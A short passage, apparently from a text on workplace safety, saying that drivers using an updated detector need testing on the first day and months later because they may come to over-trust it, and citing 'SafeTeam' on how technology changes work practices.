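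The employer should test drivers with an updated detector on the first day and again several months later, because they may check the detector carefully for a month and then start to trust it too much. SafeTeam describes how a change in technology alters the way people work, which can then require further changes to the technology.
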